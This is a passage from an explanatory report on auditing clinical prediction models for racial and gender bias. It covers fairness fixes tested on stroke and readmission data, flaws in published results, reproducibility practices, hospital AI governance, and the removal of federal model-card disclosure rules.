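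The team then predicted who would have a stroke within two years among 11,160 people with atrial fibrillation in the All of Us program. It developed the models on 8,777 patients from six states and tested them at a later date on 2,383 patients from five other states. The test patients were more often Black (28% against 9%) and had about twice the stroke rate (14.8% against 7.1%). The team tried seven types of model and measured gaps across the four combinations of race and gender.

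| Average change from the unfixed model | Synthetic, single fixes | Synthetic, combinations | Stroke, single fixes | Stroke, combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap | −0.0175 | −0.0331 | +0.0720 | +0.1627 |
| Demographic parity gap | −0.0153 | −0.0285 | +0.0608 | +0.1589 |
| AUROC | −0.0014 | −0.0125 | −0.011 | −0.048 |
| Accuracy | −0.0036 | −0.0206 | −0.015 | −0.026 |
| Share of runs that reduced the equalized odds gap | – | – | 22.3% | 26.2% |

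Even on data built to suit them, single fixes narrowed the equalized odds gap by less than 2 percentage points on average. On the stroke data, single fixes widened the average gap, and combinations of fixes widened it more than twice as much. The change in population may explain part of this, since a fix tuned to one mix of patients may not suit another. The stroke test is more informative for that reason, because hospitals also use models on patients who differ from those in the training data.

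The best result came from a random forest that combined reweighting with a balanced ensemble, which averages several models trained on samples with equal numbers from each group. Its equalized odds gap fell from 0.063 to 0.014 and its AUROC from 0.824 to 0.813, while its accuracy barely changed. The decision tree's gap fell the most in absolute terms, from 1.000 to 0.308, but the tree would still be a poor choice because the random forest had a much smaller gap and a higher AUROC even without any fixes.

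### Why the best result needs confirming

FairSelect uses the same test cohort to identify its best configurations and to report their results. With at most one fix per stage, the 11 fixes in the paper's list allow 84 combinations for each type of model, or 588 in all. If many configurations have similar true gaps, chance has probably made the smallest measured gap smaller than that configuration's true gap.

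Chance could easily account for a gap of this size. The paper does not give the number of strokes in each group, but at the cohort's average rate there would be about 50 each among Black men and Black women, and about 126 each among White men and White women. If the random forest caught 40% of strokes in every group, which would fit its overall accuracy, chance alone would produce an average TPR gap of about 0.12. The starting gap was only 0.063, so there may have been no real gap to fix.

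The published figures also contain errors. The table of combined fixes reports that the equalized odds gap for the support vector machine fell by 0.362 to 0.138, which implies a starting value of 0.500, but the baseline table gives 0.174. The real improvement would then be 0.036, about a tenth of the reported one. The table of single fixes lists an AUROC of 0.748 for logistic regression as a rise of 0.238, although it is below the baseline of 0.773. The tables give only the gaps and not each group's error rates, so readers cannot check whether any improvement came from levelling down.

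A separate confirmation set would address the selection problem. The developers would choose a fix using one set of patients, freeze the model and its thresholds, and then measure the result once on patients not used to choose it. If the gap had narrowed to 0.014 mostly by chance, it would tend to widen again. The team could have held back one or two of its five test states for this, but they would have had too few patients to show whether the fix worked. By the formula of Roy and colleagues, and again assuming a TPR of 40%, reliably detecting even the original gap of 0.063 takes about 950 strokes in the smallest group, while the whole test cohort had only about 350.

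Alberola and colleagues built some of these safeguards into FADOP. Their pipeline chooses thresholds on validation data and measures the results on a separate test set. It also rejects any fix that lowers balanced accuracy by more than 0.05. They explain that at the event rates in their two datasets, a loss of that size could mean about one more missed event for every 200 patients, or nine to ten more false alerts for every 100.

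In the public stroke dataset that Alberola and colleagues used, group-specific thresholds on a random forest reduced the combined gap in false positive and false negative rates by 39%, with almost no loss of balanced accuracy. In the HIV trial data, the best fix cut the gender gap by 56%. But that test set contained only 25 deaths, and the published error rates imply that only four were women. The team also chose this fix by comparing results on held-out data, so the figure has the same selection problem as FairSelect's. They recommend external validation in both cases.

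### Where the clinical comparisons agree

Other recent studies report larger gains than FairSelect. Dehghani, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy-fairness trade-off in ML for healthcare*, found a different winner for each of three tasks:

- Adversarial debiasing improved fairness by 95% in breast cancer diagnosis. This method trains the model against a second one that tries to guess the patient's group from the predictions.
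- Reweighting improved it by 41% in stroke prediction.
- Reject option classification improved it by nearly 50% in detecting Alzheimer's disease.

Such percentages are hard to compare, because a 95% improvement could shrink a gap from 20 points to 1 or from 1 point to 0.05. They are also the best results for each task, whereas FairSelect's averages include the failures.

Criscuolo and colleagues tested 12 fixes from AIF360 and Fairlearn with six types of model on seven health datasets. On most fairness measures, the fixes showed no statistically significant difference from each other or from the original model. The fixes that did best on fairness lowered accuracy and F1 score by about 0.1 on average. (The F1 score combines sensitivity with positive predictive value.) Their first piece of advice is to test the original model, because it may already be fair enough.

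That advice is sound, but one of their examples also shows how a weak model can pass fairness checks. Predictions that carry little information often look similar across groups. On US hospital data about patients with diabetes, the models met at least nine of the eleven fairness criteria before any fix was applied, but their accuracy ranged from only 54% to 62%. Since 57% of the patients had the outcome, predicting it for everyone would have been more accurate than using the worst model.

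The studies found that no fix works best everywhere, as did Paiva, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) on three health datasets in *FairHealthGrid*. Dehghani and colleagues also found that combining fixes from several stages did not consistently help, which matches FairSelect's stroke results. A team should therefore test each fix against the unfixed model, which may perform better. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) had already measured the trade-offs of such fixes on large clinical datasets. It recommended using fairness methods to monitor a model only if the team can relate the measures to the effects of the care that the model triggers.

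### The dispute over separate thresholds

Separate thresholds for each group are the easiest fix to apply to a purchased model, and the most contested. The clinical objection is that they treat patients with the same risk differently. If the scores are accurate and a call does as much good in either group, two patients with a 20% risk, one from each group, have the same claim to a call. Lowering the threshold only for group B would give a call to the patient in that group but not to the other.

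FairSelect's thresholding method has this problem because it picks the threshold in each group that maximizes sensitivity plus specificity. For a well-calibrated score, that threshold equals the group's base rate, which is 30% in group A and 20% in group B. A patient with a 25% risk would get a call in group B but not in group A, only because readmission is less common in group B.

Separate thresholds can also have a good clinical reason. If unrecorded readmissions make the model understate every group B patient's risk by 10 percentage points, a group B patient with a score of 15% has the same risk as a group A patient with a score of 25%. Setting group B's threshold 10 points lower would then treat patients with the same risk the same way. Correcting the scores would be better, because doctors would also see accurate risks.

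The benefit of acting may also differ between groups, so *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) allows each group its own best threshold. If a call did twice as much good for returning patients in group B, the hospital should accept six needless calls for each useful one instead of three, which gives a threshold of one in seven, or 14%. Setting that threshold would require evidence that the benefit differs, which a gap in TPR does not provide.

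Adjusting a model's thresholds may still be better than changing how it is trained. In a 2022 study of models that guide statin treatment, described in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Pfohl and colleagues found that adding fairness goals to training typically brought no greater net benefit. They preferred to train the model normally and set the thresholds afterwards.

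Separate thresholds also require staff or software to know each patient's group at the time of the decision, so wrong or missing race records would affect who gets a call.

In the United States, a race-specific threshold also raises a legal question. The regulation *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, reproduced on CustomsMobile, forbids health organizations covered by the law from discriminating through these tools on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. It covers non-automated tools that rely on thresholds as well as AI, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*.

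The National Law Review reports that the government's civil rights office has criticized tools that adjust their output by race because it says this may create or contribute to discrimination. A lower threshold for Black patients is such an adjustment, even if its purpose is to help them. But the regulation also requires organizations to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination, and a hospital could argue that the lower threshold does this. HHS, the US health department, does not prescribe steps for identifying such risks, and the regulation does not expressly permit or ban race-specific thresholds.

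The duty to identify risky tools covers those with "input variables or factors" that measure race or another protected trait. A model that is reweighted using race during training, but never receives the patient's race as an input, appears to fall outside that duty, though the general ban on discrimination still applies to it.

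## Making the audit repeatable

A committee that receives an audit may want someone else to check whether it is reproducible, replicable or robust. An audit is reproducible if another person can run the same code on the same data and get the same numbers. It is replicable if another team reaches the same conclusion with new data, and robust if the conclusion holds under other choices that a careful auditor might have made. An audit can be reproducible without being replicable or robust, because code with a mistake can produce the same wrong number every time.

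### What auditors need to record

To make the readmission audit reproducible, the team would have to write down at least the following:

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort rules | Which discharges count, and between which dates | Patients who die in hospital can't be readmitted |
| Exclusions | Each rule, in order, with the number it removes from each group | A rule can remove far more of one group |
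| Group coding | Source of the race field, merged categories, handling of "unknown" | Merging can hide a gap |
| Split | Which patients are in the training and test sets | A patient with stays in both sets is partly known to the model |
| Resampling | Any duplicated or artificial patients, and when the team added them | Copies can end up in both sets |
| Seed | The number that starts the random number generator | It can affect the split, the training and the bootstrap |
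| Threshold | The cut-off, and what happens to a score exactly on it | Many patients can share one score |
| Software | Version of each package | Defaults change between releases |
| Metrics | The formula, not just the name | "EOD" has two meanings |

Exclusions are easy to overlook because a standard flow chart shows only how many patients remain after each step. *Equiflow* (Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) presents an open Python package that also shows who remains. The user names the variables to track, such as race and age, then applies each exclusion in order and gives a reason for it. The package saves a snapshot of the cohort after every step and draws a diagram with small charts of the cohort's make-up. It also calculates how far each variable has shifted, in standard deviations. Ellen and colleagues suggest that a shift of more than 0.1 may be meaningful.

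In a case study of sepsis patients in an intensive care database, exclusions reduced the cohort from 126,750 patients to 1,094. The last step kept only patients with a result for troponin, a blood test for heart damage.

| Group | Before the troponin rule | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13,387 | 933 | 7.0% |
| African American | 1,810 | 102 | 5.6% |
| Asian | 333 | 10 | 3.0% |
| Hispanic | 666 | 11 | 1.7% |

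White patients were about four times as likely as Hispanic patients to stay in the study, but the summary figure for race was a shift of 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. Auditors should therefore read the counts as well. No auditor could learn much about Hispanic patients from a sample of 11.

Checking that the groups add up to the cohort total also helps. In the same published table, the women and men remaining after the first exclusion total 122,219, but the cohort at that point has 117,489 patients.

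Toolkits record some of these items automatically. FairCareAI exports a "reproducibility bundle" as a JSON file, which other software can read, although its documentation doesn't list what the bundle contains. Its reports also include the run's ID and time, the model's version and the settings, and users can fix the random seed for the bootstrap. Because FairCareAI starts from a finished table of predictions, the hospital has to document separately how it chose the patients and coded their race.

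The *FairSelect* team kept a manifest, a file that lists the parameters behind each of its synthetic datasets, such as how unbalanced the groups are and how the outcome labels are distorted. With the manifest, the seed and the code, another team could regenerate the same data. The paper describes the manifest only for synthetic data, but the stroke cohort needs equally detailed documentation because its exclusions and coding come from messy hospital records.

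Fixing a random seed does not guarantee consistent results. In *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026), Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients and audited two readmission models for gender bias. They set the seed to 42 and published their code, but they report the random forest's true positive rate (TPR) gap as 0.075 in one table and 0.055 in another. The published rates imply that 51 women in the test set were readmitted. The forest correctly flagged 31 of them in the first table, and flagging 30 would produce the second gap. Accuracy also differs slightly between the tables, so the team probably trained the forest twice and got different predictions for a few patients.

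Reusing a random seed can also repeat a chance error across datasets. Alu and colleagues generated five datasets with gender effects of different strengths, and in all five the model learned an effect that was too strong, by 0.28 to 0.43 on the log-odds scale. Five unrelated datasets would be unlikely to produce errors this large in the same direction by chance. If all five were generated with one seed, they may share a chance pattern, though a problem with the fitting method could also explain the errors. Running the simulation again with 20 different seeds would help distinguish the two explanations.

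### Who is in FairLogue's test set?

The FairLogue glaucoma case shows how much can depend on one missing detail. Souligne and Subbian say that the toolkit's code, synthetic data and glaucoma scripts are public on GitHub. The patient data are open only to registered researchers. Anyone can therefore check that the software runs, but checking the glaucoma results requires registration. This restriction is a reasonable way to protect health records, but it leaves other readers dependent on the written description.

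According to the paper, the cohort had 3,880 patients "before minority upsampling", and the results come from a held-out 20%. That should be 776 patients, but the rows for women and men add up to 835.

The flag rates are another clue, because a group's flag rate depends on the share of its patients who had surgery as well as on its error rates. If surgery was equally common among women and men in the test set, the reported gender gap in flag rates implies that 46% of them had surgery. The same calculation for Black men and White men, the groups with the highest and lowest flag rates, gives 56%. In the original cohort, only 18.7% of patients had surgery.

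These rough estimates suggest that upsampled rows reached the test set, but they don't explain the count. If the team had upsampled surgeries to half of the whole dataset before splitting it, the test set would have about 1,262 rows. The paper does not report whether upsampling came before the split, so an auditor would need to check the scripts.

The order of copying and splitting matters because copies made before the split can end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose developers copy every surgical patient in group B once and nobody in group A, then split the data 80/20 at random. Each surgical patient from group B in the test set has an 80% chance of having a copy in the training set. Suppose also that the model identifies every surgical patient whose copy was in the training set and half of the others in both groups. The measured TPR is then 50% for group A and 90% for group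 B (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50%), a 40-point gap even though the model performs equally well on new surgical patients in both groups.

This is an extreme example. The glaucoma model is a logistic regression, which memorizes individual patients much less than a large decision tree does. Even without memorization, a test set with too many surgeries gives misleading flag rates and positive predictive values. Developers can avoid both problems by splitting the data first and upsampling only the training set.

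### A rerun that changed the conclusion

In *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026) report rebuilding an analysis from the raw data. An earlier version of the manuscript had claimed that their multistage framework improved both predictive performance and fairness. For the rerun, they fixed the random seed, listed the software versions and saved the prediction for every record. They also stored a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if the file changes.

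The main dataset covers 101,766 US hospital stays by patients with diabetes, and the outcome is readmission within 30 days. The team kept each patient's stays together in either the training set or the test set. They compared an ordinary random forest with an adjusted one, which had extra inputs marking missing data and used weights to correct the racial mix. They then trained and tested both versions again on synthetic Medicare claims.

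| Measure | Hospital data, ordinary → adjusted | Synthetic claims, ordinary → adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.648 → 0.640 | 0.798 → 0.796 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.231 → 0.213 | 0.187 → 0.183 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.206 → 0.124 | 0.693 → 0.730 |
| Lowest group's TPR ÷ highest group's TPR | 0.444 → 0.291 | 0.656 → 0.625 |

On the hospital data, the gap in flag rates narrowed while the true positive rates became less equal. The paper calls its measure of true positive rates the "equalized odds ratio", but the formula does not include false alarms.

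The result may be mixed because the adjusted model flags fewer people. If the share flagged falls from 50% to 30% in one group and from 30% to 15% in the other, the difference between the groups shrinks from 20 points to 15, but the ratio drops from 0.6 to 0.5. An auditor would therefore report progress based on the difference alone, but the opposite based on the ratio alone.

The evidence is stronger for the narrower gap in flag rates than for the worse TPR ratio. The confidence intervals for the two TPR ratios overlap widely (0.22 to 0.69 and 0.10 to 0.55). Flag rates can be compared more directly because the team also tested a combination that used the ordinary forest for 99% of records. Its gap was 0.071 wider than the adjusted model's (confidence interval 0.015 to 0.117).

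The better Brier score means little, because a model that gave every patient the average risk of 11.16% would score 0.099, far better than either forest. The training gave readmitted patients as much total weight as all other patients, which probably made the predicted risks much too high.

Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An withdrew several earlier claims, including a 22.4% reduction that they had credited to one stage of the framework but could not reproduce. They also dropped comparisons with models that had no reproducible predictions, and the claim that routing unusual records to a separate model gave the best results. Two planned stages did not run. The final thresholds were unavailable for the stage that would have removed proxies for sensitive attributes, and the hospital data had no dates for the stage that would have corrected for changes over time.

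The paper still gives the size of the main test set as 20,203 in one place and 20,354 in another, and a heading in the discussion still says that the framework improves both fairness and performance. The team had not yet deposited its files in a public archive, so outside readers couldn't use them to resolve the discrepancy in the test set's size.

The improvement in flag rates also did not replicate on the synthetic claims, where the gap grew slightly. Synthetic records may not reflect how race relates to care in real hospitals, so this is weak evidence that the fix would fail elsewhere. A hospital should still test the fix on its own patients before relying on it.

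### Would other reasonable choices give the same answer?

A multiverse analysis runs the same study under many combinations of reasonable choices. Psychologists developed the method after many of their findings failed to replicate, and *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) adapted it to fairness. Analysts list the options for each decision and calculate the fairness measure for every combination, called a universe. They then look at how much the measure varies and which decisions cause the variation.

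Simson and colleagues used US census data to predict who has public health insurance, and measured the equalized odds difference between racial groups. They examined nine design decisions, including whether to use race as a predictor, how to group ages and which type of model to train. Each decision had two to five options, which gave 61,440 combinations, or universes.

Simson and colleagues also studied three decisions that affect only how analysts evaluate a finished model. Analysts could compare every racial group separately or compare only the majority with everyone else. They could keep or drop small groups, and they could test the model on any of seven populations, such as the full sample or only residents of Los Angeles. Together these options give 28 ways to score one model, and the researchers found that such choices can produce vastly different fairness scores.

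In the readmission example, group B could consist of two equally large communities with TPRs of 80% and 40%, and the nurses might have time for only half of the calls. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest TPR, in percentage points, for combinations of these possibilities.

| | Nurses call everyone flagged | Nurses call a random half |
|---|---|---|
| Group B as one group | 20 | 10 |
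| Group B as two communities | 40 | 20 |

With a limit of 10 points, the model passes in one case out of four. That proportion depends on which options the analysts listed, so it shouldn't be read as a 25% chance that the model is fair. The table is more useful for showing that the grouping and the number of calls both affect the result, so the hospital has to choose them on clinical grounds.

Reporting only the passing case would be fairness hacking, a term Simson and colleagues use both for changing the evaluation until the model passes and for switching to a measure it passes. The readmission model has equal positive predictive values, so a vendor could truthfully say it satisfies predictive parity and leave out the gap in missed patients. Trying many evaluations also makes an unfair model more likely to pass one by chance.

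Registering a plan in advance makes this harder. Before seeing any results, the auditors give the governance committee or a public registry a dated plan that lists the outcome, groups, threshold, main measure and largest acceptable gap. They can still run other analyses, but readers can see which ones were in the plan. FairCareAI's required fields cover part of such a plan, and every run gets a timestamp. But a user could run the audit ten times with different settings and hand over one report, so the committee needs the plan before the first run.

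The audit plan has to include the numbers. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An describe their screening for proxies as prespecified, but nobody could carry it out without the thresholds. Registering a bad plan also doesn't improve it. A team could have registered a plan to audit the care management score against patients' costs, followed it exactly, and missed the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

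Even with every choice fixed, training the model on a different random sample can change the result. Simson and colleagues cite research showing that this can change predictions for individual people. When Alu and colleagues trained and tested their logistic regression on five different divisions of the data, its accuracy averaged 75.2%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, while the TPR gap averaged 22.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.6. Some of that variation comes from testing on different patients, but the results show that the gap can vary widely even when accuracy is stable.

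To see the effect on individuals, a developer can train 100 models on bootstrap samples and count how many flag each patient. If 95 models flag a patient, two models picked at random will disagree about that patient roughly 10% of the time. If 50 do, they will disagree about half the time, and whether the patient gets a call depends on which sample the model was trained on. Disagreement rates are worth comparing between groups, because two groups can have the same TPR even though the flags in one depend much more on the training sample. A hospital can't retrain a purchased model, so it would have to ask the vendor for the figures.

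### What provenance records add

A provenance record logs where data came from and what happened to them. Alu and colleagues propose a version for fairness audits that covers the training data, the experiments developers tried and each prediction made in use. An entry for a prediction includes the time, the model version, the patient's inputs and how the model used them. Any edit to an old entry leaves a trace.

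This kind of log is most useful once a model is in clinical use. Clinicians correct diagnoses and vendors update their software, so running the current model on a patient's current record may not give the score that a nurse saw last year. With a log, auditors can recover that score and recalculate the gaps between patient groups. A log of discarded experiments would also make fairness hacking harder to hide.

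The evidence so far comes from simulated patients with four characteristics each. The logs showed that the logistic regression gave men a lower score than otherwise identical women. Switching the recorded gender from female to male changed 53 of the logistic regression's 95 borderline predictions and 31 of the random forest's 78. These checks are useful, but anyone with access to the fitted models could run them without a log.

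Auditors can also misread a detailed log. When Alu and colleagues removed gender from the logistic regression, the gap in flag rates fell from 0.174 to 0.089. With only 300 test patients, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.089. They instead suggested that other characteristics were acting as proxies for gender, although they describe generating age, body mass index and other illnesses without reference to gender.

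Their paper contains a mismatch that a provenance record could have prevented. The abstract reports that the random forest showed 57% less bias than the logistic regression, but the gaps it gives, 0.055 for the forest and 0.256 for the regression, amount to a 79% reduction. The 57% matches a different, tuned forest with a gap of 0.111. If every published number carried the ID of the run that produced it, the mismatch would be easy to spot.

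## Who must act on an audit: committees and law

After the audit of the readmission model, someone at the hospital has to decide whether nurses should act on the model's flags. At most US hospitals that use such models, a committee is partly responsible for this decision. The model often comes from a vendor, and since January 2025 a federal rule has required vendors of certified records software to disclose how they built and tested their predictive models. That requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

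### What the committee receives

FairCareAI, which audits a finished model from its predictions, can produce two reports from one run. The version for data scientists has 15 to 20 pages or more. The governance version has three to five pages and is for committee members who may not know statistics. It contains a summary with go/no-go advice, charts of overall performance, charts for each group, a list of results outside the hospital's limits, and a sign-off section. Results are marked as pass, warning or flag.

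The invented readmission model would look good on the overall charts. Its AUROC across both groups is 0.78 (rated acceptable in the documentation), and its Brier score is 0.135 (rated excellent). But the gaps in true positive rate (TPR), false positive rate and flag rate would all exceed the default limits. The committee would have to work out that the 40 extra missed patients per 1,000 discharges in group B matter most.

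A model can also get a good rating without distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones. If it assigns every patient the average risk, its Brier score is rated "excellent" whenever fewer than 18% of patients have the outcome.

The governance version leaves out the full report's sections describing the patients and analyzing gaps with their confidence intervals. Its standard charts for each group also omit calibration. A committee that saw only this version could miss that a flagged gap is based on only a few patients, or that the score understates one group's risk, so it should ask for the omitted pages too.

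The developers call all outputs advisory and leave the final decision to clinicians and committees who know the local context. In the readmission example, if the hospital withdraws the model without a replacement, group B loses the 120 useful calls per 1,000 discharges that it would have received. The audit cannot show whether the discharge service has the staff for extra outreach to group B, or how soon a better model might be available.

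### Who can stop the model

The best figures on hospital committees come from an American Hospital Association survey. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal certification program for health records software, funds and analyzes the survey. Hospitals that used predictive AI reported in the 2024 survey who was accountable for evaluating it, and they could name more than one body.

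| Accountable for evaluating predictive AI | Share of hospitals using it |
|---|---|
| Committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| Clinical decision support committee | 56% |
| Designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

The five shares add up to 278%, so the average hospital named nearly three bodies. ONC compares this with banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the models a bank relies on. The comparison is fair if each body has a different task. If their tasks overlap, each can assume that another is looking at group B's missed patients.

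The survey results cover who is accountable for evaluating a model, but not who has the power to stop it. The power to act is likely to be spread across the hospital. The head of the discharge service can add calls for patients whom the model did not flag, and IT staff can switch the flags off but may need an executive's approval. Before the model goes live, the hospital should name one person who can suspend it immediately and the body that decides whether to bring it back.

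Hospitals may treat some models as office tools and never send them to the committee, even though a model that predicts missed appointments, for example, can affect how soon a patient sees a doctor. Billing and scheduling were the fastest-growing uses of predictive AI between 2023 and 2024. Among hospitals using predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61%, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%.

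### How many hospitals check for bias

According to ONC, 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the US used predictive AI built into their records software in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. ONC's headline figure for bias checks is that 73% of the hospitals using such AI in 2023 checked at least a few of their models. The often-quoted figure of 44% matches the share that checked all or most of their models.

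| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Checked some or a few models for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Checked any model for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Checked all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Checked any model for accuracy | 80% | 82% |

The total barely changed, but more hospitals now check most of what they use. The disclosure requirement for vendors cannot have directly caused this increase, because the survey ended in September 2024 and the requirement took effect in January 2025. Vendors may have begun preparing earlier, since the government issued the rule in December 2023.

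Another 21% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 did not know whether anyone had checked their models for bias, which leaves about 5% that had checked none. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know, a department head seems unlikely to find out that a model had failed an audit.

These figures probably make hospitals look better than they are. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. ONC weighted the answers for size, ownership, region and other characteristics, but weighting cannot correct for hospitals that ignored the survey because nobody there was in charge of AI. The percentages also do not show which groups a hospital compared, how large a gap it accepted, or whether it acted on any gap it found. A hospital that looked once at results for men and women could truthfully say it had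 checked for bias.

In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a multi-hospital system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. The independent hospitals that did use it were also less likely to evaluate their models on their own patients.

### Frameworks that assign steps and owners

Several groups have tried to turn the general duty to evaluate models into a list of tasks. The most detailed list for fairness is Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL), which the Health AI Partnership, a collaboration of US health organizations, published in 2024. It covers five domains: accountability, fairness, fitness for purpose, reliability and validity, and transparency. Its tasks span eight decision points, from choosing the problem to updating or retiring the model.

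For an existing model, HEAAL lists 37 steps and the people and data each step needs. This addresses a weakness of toolkits, which compute a gap but do not assign anyone to deal with it. At the first decision point, for example, the hospital would ask whether readmissions are the right problem to work on for the worst-served patients. At the last, it would have to decide what to do about a model that still misses twice as large a share of group B's returning patients.

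The drawback is the amount of work, since a hospital with a dozen models would have to complete 444 steps. A critical access hospital, which has fewer than 25 beds, may have no data scientist to do them, yet half of these hospitals already used predictive AI in 2024. A small hospital could do the full assessment only for models used to decide who gets care and use a shorter list for the rest.

The Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, has a model card, a voluntary standard form on which the developer describes the model's intended use and patients, its training data, its performance, its known risks and any steps taken against bias. A committee can compare two products more easily if both developers fill in the card. But the developers supply the answers, and a model's good results on the patients the developer tested it on may not hold at another hospital.

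### When the vendor owns the model

ONC found that in 2024, 80% of hospitals using predictive AI had models from their records vendor. About half had models from other companies, and half had built some themselves. A hospital can switch off a vendor's model, add outreach or perhaps change the threshold, but it cannot retrain the model, so any other fix depends on the vendor.

The hospital's bargaining position is weakest when the model comes with the records software. The hospital can decline to use the model, but it can't easily threaten to switch vendors, because replacing a records system is far harder than replacing one risk score. The vendor may also see no reason to change a model for one customer's patients. Hospitals that share a vendor would have a stronger case if they ran the same audit and presented their results together.

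Much therefore depends on the contract. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay about the end of the federal disclosure rule, advises hospitals to require details of the training data, validation and monitoring plan in the purchase agreement, and to ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. For the readmission model, it would also help if the contract gave the hospital access to the predicted probabilities, set a deadline for the vendor to respond to a gap above the agreed limit, and let the hospital stop using the model without a penalty if the vendor cannot fix the problem.

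The essay also recommends keeping a record of every output that staff overrule. Its example is WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit show that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the total to 84%, so clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not.

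The 58% may include doubtful cases that the AI passed to clinicians by design, so it is not necessarily an error rate. Still, nobody could have calculated it without a record of both decisions. A hospital could keep the same kind of record for its readmission flags and compare groups. If nurses often add group B patients whom the model missed, that is an early sign of a gap and a reason to doubt error rates calculated after the nurses have stepped in.

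### The model-card rule and its removal

The federal disclosure rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-1), applied to predictive tools, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission score, that came with certified records software. According to Nonalgorithmic, developers had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. These covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

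Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. HHS said certified software supported care at more than 96% of hospitals (*HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, a government announcement on Health IT Answers). HHS expected the rule to let clinical users assess algorithms for fairness as well as validity and safety.

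HTI-1 was mainly a disclosure rule. The attributes included fairness results, but the rule did not limit the size of a gap or require anyone to act on one. A vendor could have disclosed the readmission model's 20-point TPR gap and complied fully. The rule did not cover models that a hospital built itself or bought separately from its records software.

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, to remove these requirements. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the proposal would have cut 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revised seven. ONC made the rule final on 26 October 2026. The final version cuts only 14 criteria (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still removes the model cards. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) confirms that the rule removes both the source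 attributes and the developers' risk management duties. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, with a few amendments following on 1 January 2027.

ONC defends the rule as a whole on grounds of cost, arguing in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) that fewer requirements will give developers more time for what hospitals need and bring more competitors into the market. HHS estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year, but this estimate does not show what the model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), the trade group for records vendors, welcomed several of the changes but did not mention model cards.

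When ONC proposed dropping the cards, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith. In the final rule, according to Nonalgorithmic, ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

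Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. Those teams could ask for a tool's card before it went live and later compare the vendor's promises with the results.

The defenders have the better argument about who the cards were for. A nurse on shift has no reason to open a model card, just as a doctor prescribing a drug seldom reads the trial report behind it. Low use at the bedside is therefore weak evidence about the cards' value to a committee that meets monthly. But the defenders have not shown that committees used the cards to reject or change models, and the requirement had been in effect for less than two years when ONC decided to end it.

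A hospital can measure a purchased model's gaps from predictions and outcomes alone, so defenders also go too far if they claim that hospitals cannot audit what they cannot see. But a hospital that cannot see how the model was built lacks information that could explain a gap or warn of one before patients are affected, such as whether the training data included many patients like those in group B.

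Providing this information still takes work. A vendor used to write one card for all its customers, but now each hospital that wants the same details has to negotiate for them. Large hospital systems can probably get them, but a small independent hospital has less bargaining power and fewer people who know what to ask for.

### The legal duties that remain

Nonalgorithmic argues that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal safeguard for many decision support tools inside records software, because the FDA does not review them. The rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and applies to health programs that receive federal money, which includes nearly every hospital. It bans discrimination and requires these programs to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use a protected trait as an input and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. The same rule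 leaves the legality of race-specific thresholds in doubt.

That duty to act probably covers most clinical risk models, since so many of them use age or sex. But the rule does not specify a measurement, so a hospital could try to comply without computing any error rates. An audit with a written limit and a record of the committee's decision would be much better evidence of reasonable effort.

The duty falls on the hospital even when a vendor built the model. To meet it, the hospital has to know the model's inputs, which the HTI-1 model cards included. When HHS issued the nondiscrimination rule in 2024, it said it might consider whether a hospital had received information from the developer about a tool's potential for discrimination. This weakens ONC's argument that the nondiscrimination rule makes the cards unnecessary, because hospitals could use the cards to comply with the rule.

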